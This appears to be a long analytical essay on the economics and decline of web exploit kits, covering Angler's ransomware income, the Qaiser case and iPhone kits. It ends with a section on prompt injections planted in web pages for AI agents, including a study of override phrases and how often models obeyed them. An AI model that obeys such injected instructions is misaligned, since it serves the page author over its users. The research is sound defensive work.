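Criminals who had paid for a kit and for visitors still had to make money from the computers they infected. In 2012 they usually did this by selling access to the computers, stealing passwords or tricking owners into buying useless software. By July 2015 most of Angler's infections delivered ransomware, which criminals used to demand money directly from the owners. Talos estimated that Angler's ransomware brought in more than $60 million a year, but Talos had to borrow or assume some of the figures it used.

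### What the kits installed in 2012

Grier and colleagues ranked malware families by the estimated number of lookups of the exploit domains that delivered them. ZeroAccess came first with 35 percent. A fake antivirus program called Windows Custodian had 10 percent, Karagany 9.5 percent and the password stealer SpyEye 8 percent. Adding up the 17 leading families by type gives these shares:

| Type of malware | Share of lookups | How it made money |
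|---|---|---|
| Droppers | 51% | Installed other criminals' malware for a fee |
| Password and data stealers | 21% | Collected bank logins and other data to use or sell |
| Fake antivirus | 14% | Reported infections that did not exist and charged to remove them |
| Browser hijackers | 8% | Sent the user's searches and page visits to sites that paid for visitors |
| Adware and attack tools | 4% | Showed advertisements or flooded websites with traffic |

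ZeroAccess and Karagany were droppers, which typically contacted a pay-per-install service and downloaded whatever its customers wanted to install. The researchers' test machines were isolated, so the droppers could not download anything, and the study does not show what they would have installed. Some victims' computers probably also ended up with password stealers or fake antivirus programs.

Browser hijackers could also supply exploit kits with new victims. The hijackers' owners sold visitors to buyers, some of whom sent those visitors to exploit pages.

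None of the 17 families is ransomware, and Grier and colleagues do not list it among the ways to make money from an infected computer. But that August the FBI warned about a ransomware program called Reveton, according to WIRED's *How police caught the UK's most notorious porn ransomware baron* (2019). Ransomware was therefore either still rare in drive-by downloads that spring or among the programs that the droppers fetched later.

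### The turn to ransomware

Reveton filled the screen with a message that appeared to come from the police, accused the victim of a crime and demanded a fine. It did not encrypt or delete files. A victim could usually remove it by starting Windows in safe mode and running a security scan. Later ransomware encrypted files, so removing the program did not restore them.

Angler was delivering the newer kind of ransomware by the spring of 2015. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Angler exploit kit pushes new variant of ransomware* (2015) describes a version of TeslaCrypt that gave each infected computer its own bitcoin address for payment. This would have helped the criminals tell who had paid, and it made their total income harder for outsiders to work out.

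In July 2015 more than 60 percent of Angler's infections delivered ransomware, either TeslaCrypt or its rival Cryptowall. Most of the other significant payloads were Bedep, a program that downloaded further malware. Biasini also mentions programs that recorded what people typed and click fraud, in which infected computers generate fake clicks on advertisements. These shares are not directly comparable with those for 2012, which covered all kits and counted lookups instead of infections, but the change is too large to be explained by the difference in method.

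Ransomware could earn far more than selling access did. An infected computer in the United States or Britain had sold for at most 18 cents. A $300 ransom brings in more than that per infection even if only one victim in 1,600 pays.

### How Talos arrived at $60 million

Biasini's estimate starts with the Angler relay whose log Talos had obtained. The income from its one day of activity was

9,000 × 0.40 × 0.62 × 0.029 × $300 ≈ $19,400

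About 9,000 addresses received an exploit, and 40 percent of them, or 3,600, became infected. Of those, 62 percent, or 2,232, got ransomware. If 2.9 percent of the ransomware victims paid, that makes about 65 people at $300 each, or $19,500. The published result, $19,419, differs slightly because of rounding.

If all 147 relays that the health server contacted in a month earned as much as this one, the network took in $2.85 million a month, or $34.3 million a year. Talos attributed about half of the Angler activity it had seen to this network, so Biasini doubled the annual figure to estimate Angler's total. The unrounded result is $68.5 million, which Biasini reported as more than $60 million.

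| Factor | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that received an exploit | About 9,000 | Talos's count from one relay's log |
| Share of those infected | 40% | Cisco's earlier research |
| Share of infections with ransomware | 62% | Talos's data on Angler in July 2015 |
| Share of victims who paid | 2.9% | US-CERT, by way of the security company Symantec |
| Average ransom | $300 | No source given |
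| Relays per month | 147 | Talos's data on the health server |
| Months per year at this level | 12 | Assumption |
| This network's share of Angler | About half | Talos's estimate from the activity it saw |

The share of victims who paid is the most doubtful of these factors. Biasini does not say which ransomware the 2.9 percent describes, and people who could remove a lock screen for free had less reason to pay than people who had lost their files. The income is proportional to every factor, so if only 1 percent paid, the network earned $11.8 million a year instead of $34.3 million. The annual figure also depends on July, with its two zero-days, having been a typical month.

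The 62 percent doesn't quite fit the relay either. Limestone hosted the relay, and Biasini reports that in Talos's data, Angler servers at the two largest hosts, Limestone and Hetzner, delivered only ransomware. At 100 percent, the relay would have earned $31,300, and a network of 147 such relays would have earned $55 million a year. Angler's total need not rise, because the 62 percent is an average over all its infections. If this network delivered more ransomware than average, the rest of Angler delivered less.

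Biasini describes the $34 million as the income of a single adversary, but several people may have shared it, since one set of relays could have served several of the kit's customers. The figure is an estimate of income before expenses, and no part of it comes from payment records.

### What a thousand visits were worth

The earlier formula for the cost of infections used s for the share of visitors infected, p for the price of a thousand visits, R for the monthly rent and N for monthly visits. If each infection earns v dollars on average, the profit per thousand visits is

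1000 × s × v − p − 1000 × R / N

Talos's figures give an average income per infection of 0.62 × 0.029 × $300, or $5.39. About 4 percent of the addresses that received any page from the relay became infected, so a thousand visitors brought in about $216. (Counting only the people who received an exploit gives $2,158, but a customer who bought visitors had to pay for the others too.)

The table compares this with two Blackhole examples, in which the criminal sold the infected computers at the prices of the time. All four rows assume 300,000 visits a month at $3 per thousand. Blackhole rented for $500 a month. For Angler, the table uses the $7,000 a month that its rival Neutrino charged in 2016.

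| Example | Share infected | Income per infection | Income per thousand visits | Profit per thousand visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole, American or British visitors | 10% | $0.10–0.18 | $10–18 | $5–13 |
| Blackhole, visitors from outside the US and Europe | 10% | Under $0.01 | Under $1 | A loss of over $3 |
| Angler, Talos's figures | 4% | $5.39 | $216 | $189 |
| Angler, half as many infections and 1% of victims paying | 2% | $1.86 | $37 | $11 |

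The second row helps explain why customers filtered visitors by country. The last row shows how sensitive the profit is to Talos's assumptions. With half the infection rate and about a third of the payment rate, income falls by more than 80 percent, and profit falls further, by 94 percent, because the costs stay the same. Angler would then have been no more profitable per visit than Blackhole, despite having at least twice the income.

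By Talos's figures, a thousand visitors were worth 72 times the highest price that SellMeYourTraffic had paid for them in 2012, and 270 times the lowest. An inflated estimate could explain part of that gap but hardly all of it, since the income would fall to the highest price, $3, only if one victim in 2,500 paid.

Each Angler infection in 2015 earned at least 30 times as much as a Blackhole infection in 2012. That accounts for the whole increase between the two figures, because Angler infected a smaller share of its visitors than Blackhole did in these examples. Most of the rise came from demanding $300 from a computer's owner instead of selling the computer to another criminal. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because whoever bought an infected computer in 2012 presumably expected to earn more than its price.

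Scarce skills and contacts could explain why the price of traffic did not have to rise to match Angler's income. Website owners and advertising companies also sold visitors to ordinary businesses, so the price depended mostly on what visitors were worth to those businesses. A criminal needed much more than visitors to earn Angler's income, including working exploits, advertising accounts that survived complaints, and a way to collect ransoms without getting caught. The people who could provide these things were in a position to keep most of the profit.

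### Zain Qaiser's advertisements

In April 2019 a British court sentenced Zain Qaiser to six years and five months in prison. He had bought advertising on pornographic websites for a Russian-speaking group that, according to the National Crime Agency, owned and operated Angler. The advertisements led users to Angler, which installed Reveton and other malware. Reveton's victims faced ransom demands of between $300 and $1,000.

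Qaiser handled the work that required good English and a knowledge of advertising. He used forged identity documents to pose as a legitimate agency and bid for advertising space. An investigator told WIRED that Qaiser knew what visitors from each country were worth and how much more to pay for new visitors than for returning ones. Advertising companies kept closing the group's accounts, and the group created new identities as often as once a month. Later it set up front companies that claimed to place advertisements for their own clients.

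ITV News' *Hacker Zain Qaser who blackmailed porn site visitors* (2019) reports that a criminal known as "JP Morgan" gave Qaiser access to the ransomware in return for a share of the profits. A broker with the same nickname had bought exploits for Paunch, the author of Blackhole. The two may have been the same person, but the court reports don't confirm it.

Only parts of the chain from advertisement to payment are public:

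- **Advertisements shown.** The National Crime Agency calculated that one of the advertisements appeared on 21 million browsers a month, according to Tripwire, a security company.
- **Visitors redirected.** The agency's published account gives no figure.
- **Infections.** The agency says the campaign targeted hundreds of millions of computers and infected millions, without giving a number for any one advertisement.
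- **Payments.** The number of people who paid is unknown.
- **Income.** Investigators believed the network could have made more than £4 million, as LBC's *Student Hacker Jailed For Blackmailing Porn Users* (2019) reports. The agency traced more than £700,000 to Qaiser and thinks the true amount was much higher.

Police found copies of three control panels on Qaiser's laptop. Together, the panels probably recorded much of what Talos had to estimate, but the agency's account does not include the figures. The Angler panel showed infection rates and whether antivirus programs recognised the kit's code. The Reveton panel showed the number of infections and how much money the traffic produced. The third panel controlled the advertisements and the scripts behind them.

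The group's earnings allow a rough check on Talos's estimate of income per infection. If the group infected at least two million computers and made about £4 million, it earned at most £2 per infection, or about $3. Talos's figures work out to $5.39 for an average Angler infection and $8.70 for one with ransomware. This suggests that Talos's estimate was too high, though not wildly so. The evidence is weak because "millions" is vague, £4 million may be well below the true total, and Reveton was easier to remove than the ransomware of 2015.

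At one point the group was spending $50,000 a month on advertising. If it made £4 million in the 22 months between September 2012, when Qaiser's offences are thought to have started, and his first arrest in July 2014, the $50,000 was almost a fifth of its average monthly income. In the calculation from Talos's figures, traffic at $3 per thousand visits costs only 1.4 percent of the income. The $50,000 may have been a peak and the group may have earned more than £4 million, but both figures would have to be very misleading to explain the difference. Visitors from large advertising networks probably cost much more than the indiscriminate traffic that SellMeYourTraffic bought, partly because advertisers also pay for people who see an advertisement and never click.

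Collecting the ransoms was expensive too. Bitcoin was not yet in wide use, so Reveton victims paid by buying a MoneyPak, a voucher for topping up a prepaid card, and typing its number into a form on the locked screen. Raymond Uadiale, then a graduate student in Florida, moved this money onto prepaid debit cards, turned it into cash and sent about 70 percent to a distributor in Britain through Liberty Reserve, a digital currency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Sentenced to Prison for Role in Connection with Reveton* does not name the distributor, but WIRED reports that Uadiale's indictment described laundering money for "K!NG", the name Qaiser used online.

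Uadiale sent about $93,640 between October 2012 and late March 2013. If that was 70 percent of the total, victims had paid about $134,000, or between 134 and 446 ransoms at Reveton's prices. That total is roughly $22,000 a month, less than half of what the group at one point spent on advertising, so the group must have had other launderers or spent much less on advertising in those months. If Angler's network had paid the same 30 percent fee in 2015, it would have kept $24 million of its $34 million before other expenses. Bitcoin may have made laundering cheaper by then.

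Estimates of Qaiser's own earnings also vary. ITV News puts them at more than £500,000 and LBC at more than £550,000. Dearden, in *Hacker who blackmailed porn users into handing him money after they clicked*, reports that prosecutors suspected Qaiser of hiding money in offshore accounts and planned to confiscate almost £116,000. Qaiser admitted receiving that amount while on bail, but investigators had traced £700,000.

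### What victims and everyone else lost

Criminals can earn much less than their victims lose. By Talos's figures, one relay infected 2,232 computers with ransomware in a day, and about 65 of the owners paid. The others paid nothing, but they had to clean up their computers and may have lost their files. If each of them lost only $50 in time and data, together they lost about $108,000, more than five times what the criminals received.

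Other payloads caused losses for people whose computers were never infected. Advertisers paid for fake clicks, and banks may have had to refund customers whose accounts thieves had emptied. When advertising agencies tried to stop Qaiser's malicious advertisements, he threatened them and flooded at least two with traffic to knock them offline. The National Crime Agency says this cost the companies at least £500,000, equal to about 70 percent of the income it could trace to Qaiser.

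*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates costs into three kinds. Direct costs are what victims lose. Indirect costs fall on society more widely, for example when people stop using online banking because they no longer trust it. Defence costs include antivirus software and the work of installing updates. The British Ministry of Defence had asked for the study because of doubts about earlier, much larger estimates.

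The results suggest that defence costs far more than the crimes that depend entirely on computers. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, summarises the 2012 figures as about 10 cents per person for these crimes and about $100 per person for defence. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by most of the same team, repeated the exercise and put the crimes at tens of cents per person a year and defence at tens of dollars.

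Talos's estimate for Angler is consistent with this. If all $60 million had come from the roughly 320 million people in the United States, each would have lost about 19 cents a year. Angler's victims lived in many countries, so the real cost per person was lower. But this counts only ransoms, and people who did not pay could have lost several times as much in total.

It would be wrong to compare all the defence spending with the tens of cents in losses, because the same defences also protect against online payment fraud, which cost people tens of dollars a year. Losses might also have been much higher without antivirus software and updates. The figures do not measure how many infections each dollar of defence prevented.

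Anderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that society should spend less on protection and more on catching criminals. They consider the authorities particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals, as exploit kit sellers did. Even in Qaiser's case, where police had the laptop and more than 3,200 chat logs, almost five years passed between the first arrest and the sentence, partly because his detention on mental health grounds halted the trial planned for 2018.

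## Why exploit kits declined and what replaced them

Exploit kit traffic reached a record in January 2016, fell by more than 90 percent within six months and was still falling a year later. Arrests, restrictions on Java and Flash, and better returns from other kinds of crime could each help explain the decline. Arrests probably explain why traffic fell so suddenly in June 2016. But kits had recovered from a similar setback in 2013, and the restrictions on plugins are the most likely reason they did not recover this time.

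### How far the traffic fell

Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, also tracked exploit kits. According to Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016), the kit traffic it observed fell by 96 percent between the beginning of April and the middle of June. Traffic then levelled off. Proofpoint's *The Storm After the Calm* puts it 93 percent below the January peak in the third quarter, and Proofpoint's *Quarterly Threat Summary* gives the same figure for the fourth. (One sentence in the year-end report has traffic at "93% of Q1 levels", but the other figures show that this is a slip.)

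Microsoft published encounter rates, the share of computers running its security software that reported a given threat during a quarter.

| Kit | July–Sept 2015 | Oct–Dec 2015 | Jan–March 2016 | April–June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | 0.71% | 0.92% | 0.53% | 0.40% |
| RIG | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Neutrino | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

By this measure Angler peaked in late 2015, slightly earlier than Proofpoint's total for all kits. The rates exclude attacks that Internet Explorer blocked before the security software saw them, so they may not follow total traffic closely. A computer counted if it encountered Angler even once in a quarter, so Angler's rate for April to June could be high even though the kit vanished in early June.

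Microsoft counted Internet Explorer's own blocks separately. Avena, Capriotti and colleagues (2017), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 22*, report that Angler alone regularly accounted for more than a million blocked pages a month in 2016 before it disappeared. RIG, which led the market in early 2017, never came close to that level. According to a Microsoft post archived by Vulners, Angler infected about 100,000 machines a month in the first five months of 2016. Both figures could be right, because one machine can encounter many blocked pages.

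RIG's traffic roughly halved in April 2017 and halved again in May, according to Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* (2017). If the other kits declined at the same rate, total exploit kit traffic by then was about 2 percent of its January 2016 peak.

### Arrests and server takedowns

Paunch's arrest in October 2013 ended Blackhole, but the trade in exploit kits continued. Sophos found that rival kits flourished afterwards and that Angler was pulling ahead of them by 2015. Biasini describes an arms race to replace Blackhole, which ended with a more sophisticated kit in the lead.

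Talos's action against Angler in October 2015 had even less effect. Limestone stopped hosting Angler's relays, and Cisco updated its products to block redirects to them. Threatpost reported that this had "effectively nullified" half of the kit's activity. But Angler's encounter rate rose by 30 percent in the last quarter of the year. The quarterly figure might not show a brief drop in October, and the rate might have risen further without the action. Still, Angler evidently recovered any losses within weeks.

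In June 2016, Russian authorities arrested about 50 people in connection with Lurk, malware that had allegedly stolen about $45 million from Russian banks. Angler disappeared within a week, and researchers saw no activity from it after 7 June.

Good evidence links Lurk to Angler. Talos listed more than 125 domains that Lurk's operators used to control infected computers, and found that one email account had registered about 85 percent of them. The same account had registered a domain that delivered payloads for an Angler server, and others that redirected visitors to the kit. Kafeine, the researcher who tracked exploit kits, told SecurityWeek that Lurk had spread through its own variant of Angler since 2012, a year before researchers discovered the kit. Stoyanov, an investigator at Kaspersky Lab, suggested in an email to The Register (2016) that Lurk's owners ran Angler as a side business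 and rented it to other gangs.

Biasini concedes that nobody can be certain of the connection. The account might have belonged to someone who registered domains for several gangs. The timing also doesn't quite fit, because some customers left about three weeks before Angler vanished. On 11 May Proofpoint saw Neutrino delivering CryptXXX, a ransomware program that had previously come only from Angler, and Angler's traffic was falling steeply by the middle of that month. These customers may have known that Angler's operators were in trouble, or they may have left for other reasons.

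Prices support the view that Angler's removal caused the sudden fall. Loeb (2016) reports that Neutrino's operators doubled their rent when Angler vanished and also stopped offering weekly rentals. A higher price alongside much lower traffic suggests that customers still wanted kits but had fewer to choose from. If criminals had lost interest in exploit kits, Neutrino's operators would have had to cut their price.

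The supply of exploit kits kept shrinking. Nuclear disappeared soon after Talos and another security company, Check Point, published research on it. Neutrino withdrew from the open market in September, reportedly to serve a few selected customers.

### The case against Maksim Silnikau

American prosecutors have linked Angler to a Belarusian, Maksim Silnikau, who used the names "J.P. Morgan" and "xxx" online. The broker who bought exploits for Paunch called himself J.P. Morgan, as did Zain Qaiser's contact, and Angler's control panel carried the name "XXX". In August 2026, one case against Silnikau ended in a 16-year prison sentence for running Ransom Cartel, a ransomware business whose customers attacked at least 18 organisations between 2021 and 2023 (The Record, *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*).

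The Angler charges are part of a separate case in New Jersey. According to Security Affairs, that case was still unresolved in August 2026 and two co-defendants were at large. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the three defendants used malicious advertisements to distribute Angler, other malware and online scams from 2013 to 2022. If so, the scheme continued for almost six years after the kit disappeared.

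The Record reports that Silnikau is also believed to have developed Angler. If so, the Lurk arrests of June 2016 missed the kit's developer, whom Spanish police did not arrest until July 2023. (The Record also gives 2024 for the arrest, but 2023 fits better with an extradition in August 2024, about a year after the arrest.) Angler might then have lost its servers and some of its staff in the Lurk arrests. Alternatively, Silnikau's group may have supplied visitors to a kit that the Lurk gang ran. A trial in New Jersey could settle who ran Angler.

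### Restrictions on Java and Flash

Java provides the clearest comparison of exploit kits before and after a restriction. In every month of 2013, Java exploits made up between 84.6 and 98.5 percent of Microsoft's exploit-kit detections. The share stayed in that range even in the last months of the year, after Paunch's arrest, so the other kits kept targeting Java after the leading kit was lost.

Three changes followed:

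- **Late 2013.** Internet Explorer 11 let security software check a page before the browser loaded any plugins.
- **January 2014.** Java began to require applets to carry a digital signature by default. Sophos dates the move away from Java exploits to this change.
- **September 2014.** Internet Explorer began to block outdated versions of Java by default and urge users to update.

By the following summer, neither Sophos nor Talos could find a Java exploit in Angler. Java attacks had also become rare in Microsoft's data, where no single exploit reached more than about 0.018 percent of computers in any quarter of the year to June 2016. But that figure leaves out exploits that Microsoft recorded under a kit's name and those that Internet Explorer blocked first, so the Angler findings are stronger evidence.

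Blocking outdated versions dealt directly with patch lag. Internet Explorer updated automatically through Windows, so Microsoft could protect people from old versions of Java before they updated it themselves.

The restrictions nearly ended attacks on Java, but exploit kits switched to Flash, and their traffic reached a record high less than two years after the last of the three changes.

Restrictions on Flash came more gradually. Chrome and Firefox confined it in a sandbox or refused to run outdated versions, and in July 2015 Firefox temporarily blocked all Flash content because of the Hacking Team zero-days. Sophos advised people who could not remove Flash to use click-to-play, which runs plugin content only when the user clicks on it. Biasini found that Angler sent most of its exploits to Internet Explorer users, and the measures in Chrome and Firefox help explain why.

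Adobe also made Flash flaws harder to exploit. In April 2016 the Magnitude kit began using a Flash flaw five days before Adobe fixed it. Protections that Adobe had already added to the latest version blocked the exploit, so it worked only on people who were behind with their updates. A zero-day would normally have worked on everyone with Flash.

Kits were adding far fewer exploits by then. Trend Micro counted 17 flaws that kits began targeting in 2015. The Microsoft post archived by Vulners lists only three flaws that were disclosed in 2016 and used by kits that year, although Microsoft's report on the first half of 2016 lists four. Neutrino did not exploit one of them, an Internet Explorer flaw, until 65 days after the fix, by which time other researchers had published a working exploit that kit authors could copy. According to Zscaler, RIG was still using that flaw in the spring of 2017.

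Kit authors looked for another plugin to attack. Flash's share of the harmful plugin objects that Microsoft detected on malicious pages fell from 99.2 percent in late 2015 to 69.3 percent in the second quarter of 2016. Attacks on Silverlight increased as kits added exploits for two of its flaws, but it was probably installed on too few computers to replace Flash as a target.

The number of vulnerable browsers was shrinking too. Unit 42 cites figures for May 2017 in which Internet Explorer 11 and Edge, its replacement in Windows 10, together had only 19 percent of the desktop market. That figure somewhat understates the number of potential victims because it leaves out older versions of Internet Explorer, which were easier to attack, but it also counts Edge users, who were hardly potential victims at all. Avena and colleagues found that kits often did not show their exploit pages to people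 using Edge or Windows 10, because the attack would probably fail and might expose the kit.

### Better returns elsewhere

Proofpoint attributes the decline to falling success rates but did not publish those rates. It found that many of the largest criminal groups had abandoned kits by the end of 2016, while mid-sized groups kept using them on a smaller scale.

A rough calculation suggests that the large groups did not leave because kits had become unprofitable. With the same symbols as in the earlier profit formula, a customer breaks even when the share of visitors infected is

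s = (p + 1000 × R / N) / (1000 × v)

The table uses Talos's average income per infection (v = $5.39), a price of $3 per thousand visits (p = $3), and Neutrino's rent before and after the increase.

| Visits per month | Break-even share at $3,500 a month | Break-even share at $7,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 300,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

In the log from one Angler relay, about 4 percent of all visitors became infected. At that rate, Neutrino's price increase would have made the smaller customer lose money. The larger customer could have made money even after the success rate fell by almost 90 percent. Talos's income figure may be too high, in which case every threshold in the table is too low. Even so, rent mattered much less to large groups, so they probably left because they could earn more in other ways.

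Email was the obvious alternative. In 2015, Proofpoint called a campaign large if it sent hundreds of thousands of malicious messages. By the end of 2016, large campaigns regularly sent hundreds of millions. Most carried a ransomware program called Locky in an attachment. Attackers had to persuade recipients to open it, but they did not need an unpatched flaw in the recipients' browsers.

Some criminals moved from kits to email. CryptXXX had spread mainly through kits since its discovery in April 2016, but Proofpoint found it in email campaigns in July, just after kit traffic collapsed. Links in malicious emails had once commonly led to exploit kits, but by December only 1 percent did. Nearly all the rest led to phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

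The availability of email cannot by itself explain why it replaced kits. Locky was already spreading by email in February 2016, when kit traffic was near its record, so criminals evidently found both methods worthwhile at the time.

Email and exploit kits were also both disrupted that June. Necurs, a huge botnet (a network of infected computers under one group's control) that sent most of the Locky emails, stopped at about the same time as Angler. It returned after three weeks, and email attacks set new records that summer while kit traffic stayed low. This does not prove that criminals preferred email, because Angler did not return and we do not know what would have happened to kit traffic if it had.

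### Why Angler had no successor

Arrests removed the leading exploit kit in both 2013 and 2016, but kits recovered only after the first. When Blackhole disappeared in 2013, Java still ran applets from almost any website, so other kit authors could exploit the same flaws. They could then switch to Flash when Java was restricted. By the time Angler disappeared in 2016, Java was closed to the kits, Flash was much harder to exploit and fewer people used Internet Explorer, so the remaining kits had lost their best targets.

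Two arrests are weak evidence for a general rule, and email was also more attractive in 2016 than in 2013. But what happened to RIG the next year supports the same explanation. Unit 42 describes how pseudo-Darkleech, a long-running operation that redirected visitors from hacked websites, used Angler until June 2016. It then switched to Neutrino, and in September to RIG. Its operators changed suppliers twice in four months to keep using exploit kits.

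Pseudo-Darkleech disappeared at the end of March 2017, although RIG was still for sale. A similar operation called EITest stopped sending visitors to RIG a few weeks later. RIG declined that spring mostly because it lost these two customers. Nobody had arrested its operators, and the security company RSA acted against its domains only after traffic had started to drop. At least for EITest, kits had apparently become less profitable than the alternatives.

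### What happened to the visitors

EITest still controlled the hacked websites that had supplied RIG with visitors, and began sending those visitors to technical support scams instead. The scam pages claimed that the computer was infected, played a recorded warning and reopened whenever the user tried to close them. Unit 42 found that many users could close the pages only by ending the browser in Windows' task manager.

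Other pages persuaded visitors to install malware themselves. One showed Chrome users a message about a missing font and offered a file to fix it. Another offered a fake Flash update. Unit 42 saw some web addresses lead to RIG one day and to a fake Flash installer the next. Both delivered the same malware, so the attackers had replaced only the exploit.

More recent attacks trick visitors into running a malicious command themselves. In one technique, ClickFix, a page displays a fake error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. The page copies a command to the clipboard and displays instructions to paste it into a Windows program and press Enter. The command then downloads the malware. Updating the browser does not prevent this, since the attack does not exploit a browser flaw.

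Unlike drive-by downloads, fake updates and pasted commands require the visitor to do something, so an attentive person can refuse. Attackers can make up for the lower success rate because they are no longer limited to people with outdated software.

A few exploit kits survived on a smaller scale. Magnitude, which had been running since 2013, reached people in Southeast Asia through advertisements for gambling, pornography and currency trading, and infected their computers with ransomware. Unit 42 still saw signs of Magnitude and RIG almost every day in mid-2017. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, also kept finding pages that attacked their visitors. In March 2017 these made up 0.17 of every 1,000 pages in its index, but 7.4 of every 1,000 in Taiwan.

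Another kit, DNSChanger, targeted home internet routers, which people rarely updated. It reached them through the browser of someone on the same network, often using a malicious advertisement. It changed the router's DNS settings without infecting that person's computer or phone, and the attackers could then redirect every device in the home. Proofpoint saw widespread use of the kit in December 2016 and thought routers might be a new direction for exploit kits.

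### iPhone exploit kits

Criminals have recently used an exploit kit against iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that attackers could combine into five complete ways of taking over a phone. It worked on iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that the phone security company iVerify found the same kit independently and published its own analysis on the same day.

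Google first saw parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company used them against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed the kit in hidden frames on many hacked Ukrainian websites, but attacked only certain iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China was using the kit on a very large number of fake financial websites to attack any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone, in any location.

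Like the older kits, Coruna chose exploits to suit each visitor's device and software. It stopped if the user was browsing privately or had turned on Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that gives extra protection. The criminals' payload searched the phone for the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency wallets, and could download modules to steal from 18 wallet apps.

The attacks also depended on people being slow to update their phones. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, almost two years before Google found the criminal websites, and Coruna did not work on the latest version of iOS. Some of the fake sites asked people to visit on an iPhone, which suggests that the criminals had trouble getting enough suitable visitors. Google does not estimate how many phones the criminals infected, so we can't compare Coruna's reach with that of Blackhole or Angler.

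Google does not know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects there is an active market for second-hand exploits. Paunch had similarly passed exploits down from Cool to Blackhole. Coruna may not be an isolated case. On 18 March 2026, two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group described DarkSword, a second set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

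## What attacks on web-reading AI agents have been found so far

Thousands of web pages contain instructions meant for AI systems. Most of these instructions are jokes or attempts by site owners to keep AI crawlers away, and only a few are meant for theft or sabotage. Researchers have found pages designed to make agents pay, and criminals selling tools that write such pages. But as of early December 2026, no public report appears to have confirmed a mass campaign, or a payment by any agent outside a test.

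### How common injections are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes the broadest search so far. It covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and searched every page for them. They also searched the HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display.

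Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as the injections themselves, so the researchers grouped similar matches and checked by hand whether the text gave an AI system an instruction or only discussed the subject. On Common Crawl, 12,075 of the 27,860 matches contained instructions to an AI system.

The team also used Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, to find servers that Common Crawl had missed. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. But the researchers took only matching pages from these two sources, so there is no count of the pages without injections. Only Common Crawl can give a rate:

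9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

By host, the rate is 285 out of 24.8 million, or about 11 per million. As a rough comparison, Microsoft's search engine found 170 pages per million that attacked their visitors in March 2017, when exploit kits were already in steep decline. Most of the 8 pages per million do not attack visitors in that sense.

The true rate is probably higher than 8. The phrase list misses injections with unusual wording, most injections in other languages, and text that is encoded or broken up with invisible characters. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media. It also stores each page as the server sent it, so the search would miss text that a script decodes in the browser.

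Cloaking is a more serious gap, because a server could send the injection to AI agents but not to Common Crawl. Crawlers that looked for exploit kits had the same problem.

If the search found only one in ten of the pages with injections, the true rate would be 80 per million, not 8. Nobody knows what fraction it found, but that fraction is probably lower for criminals than for pranksters, who have little reason to hide from a crawler. The study therefore probably understates the malicious share of injections too.

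### Who wrote the injections, and why

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl injections by who had added them to the page.

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Pages per million searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 | 6.2 |
| Contributors, such as employers posting job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 | 1.7 |
| Users, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 | 0.1 |

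There is no category for injections that hackers add to other people's sites, as exploit kit customers did with their redirects. Such an injection would presumably count as the site operator's own text.

Most of the injections were near copies of one another. Ignoring small differences, such as the subject of a story the AI was supposed to tell, leaves 363 templates, and 54 of them covered 95 percent of cases. The most common was an instruction to answer with random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the combined data. Almost exactly as many hosts, 1,017, used a header called X-LLM. This suggests that one operator or one piece of server software was responsible for these injections, so the number of hosts is a poor guide to how many people were involved.

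More than half of the injections, 8,469, were instructions to produce useless output of this kind. Khodayari and colleagues class them as offensive. Many would be better described as defences, because site operators had added most of the injections on Common Crawl and had an obvious reason to make their pages useless to AI crawlers.

About 4,100 injections tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. About 3,100 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a telltale word. About 1,500 promoted a product, a person or a source of information. An injection could belong to more than one of these groups.

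Attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions were very rare, appearing in 13 injections on 10 hosts. The researchers had no category for forced payments, which suggests that they found few or none.

Injections also stayed online far longer than exploit pages did. Of the Common Crawl pages with a copy in the Internet Archive from a year earlier, 66 percent already had an injection then. The median exploit domain in 2012 was in use for 2.5 hours. The method exaggerates the difference because it starts from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it misses injections that had already been removed. Injections looked less persistent when followed forward, with about a third of those in the body of a page gone by January 2026. Still, attackers who leave the same text in place for a year are evidently not worried about blocklists.

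### How often models followed the injections

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 injections at random, each with different wording, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent.

| Form of the page | Trials in which the model followed the injection | Trials that ended in an error |
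|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without formatting | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
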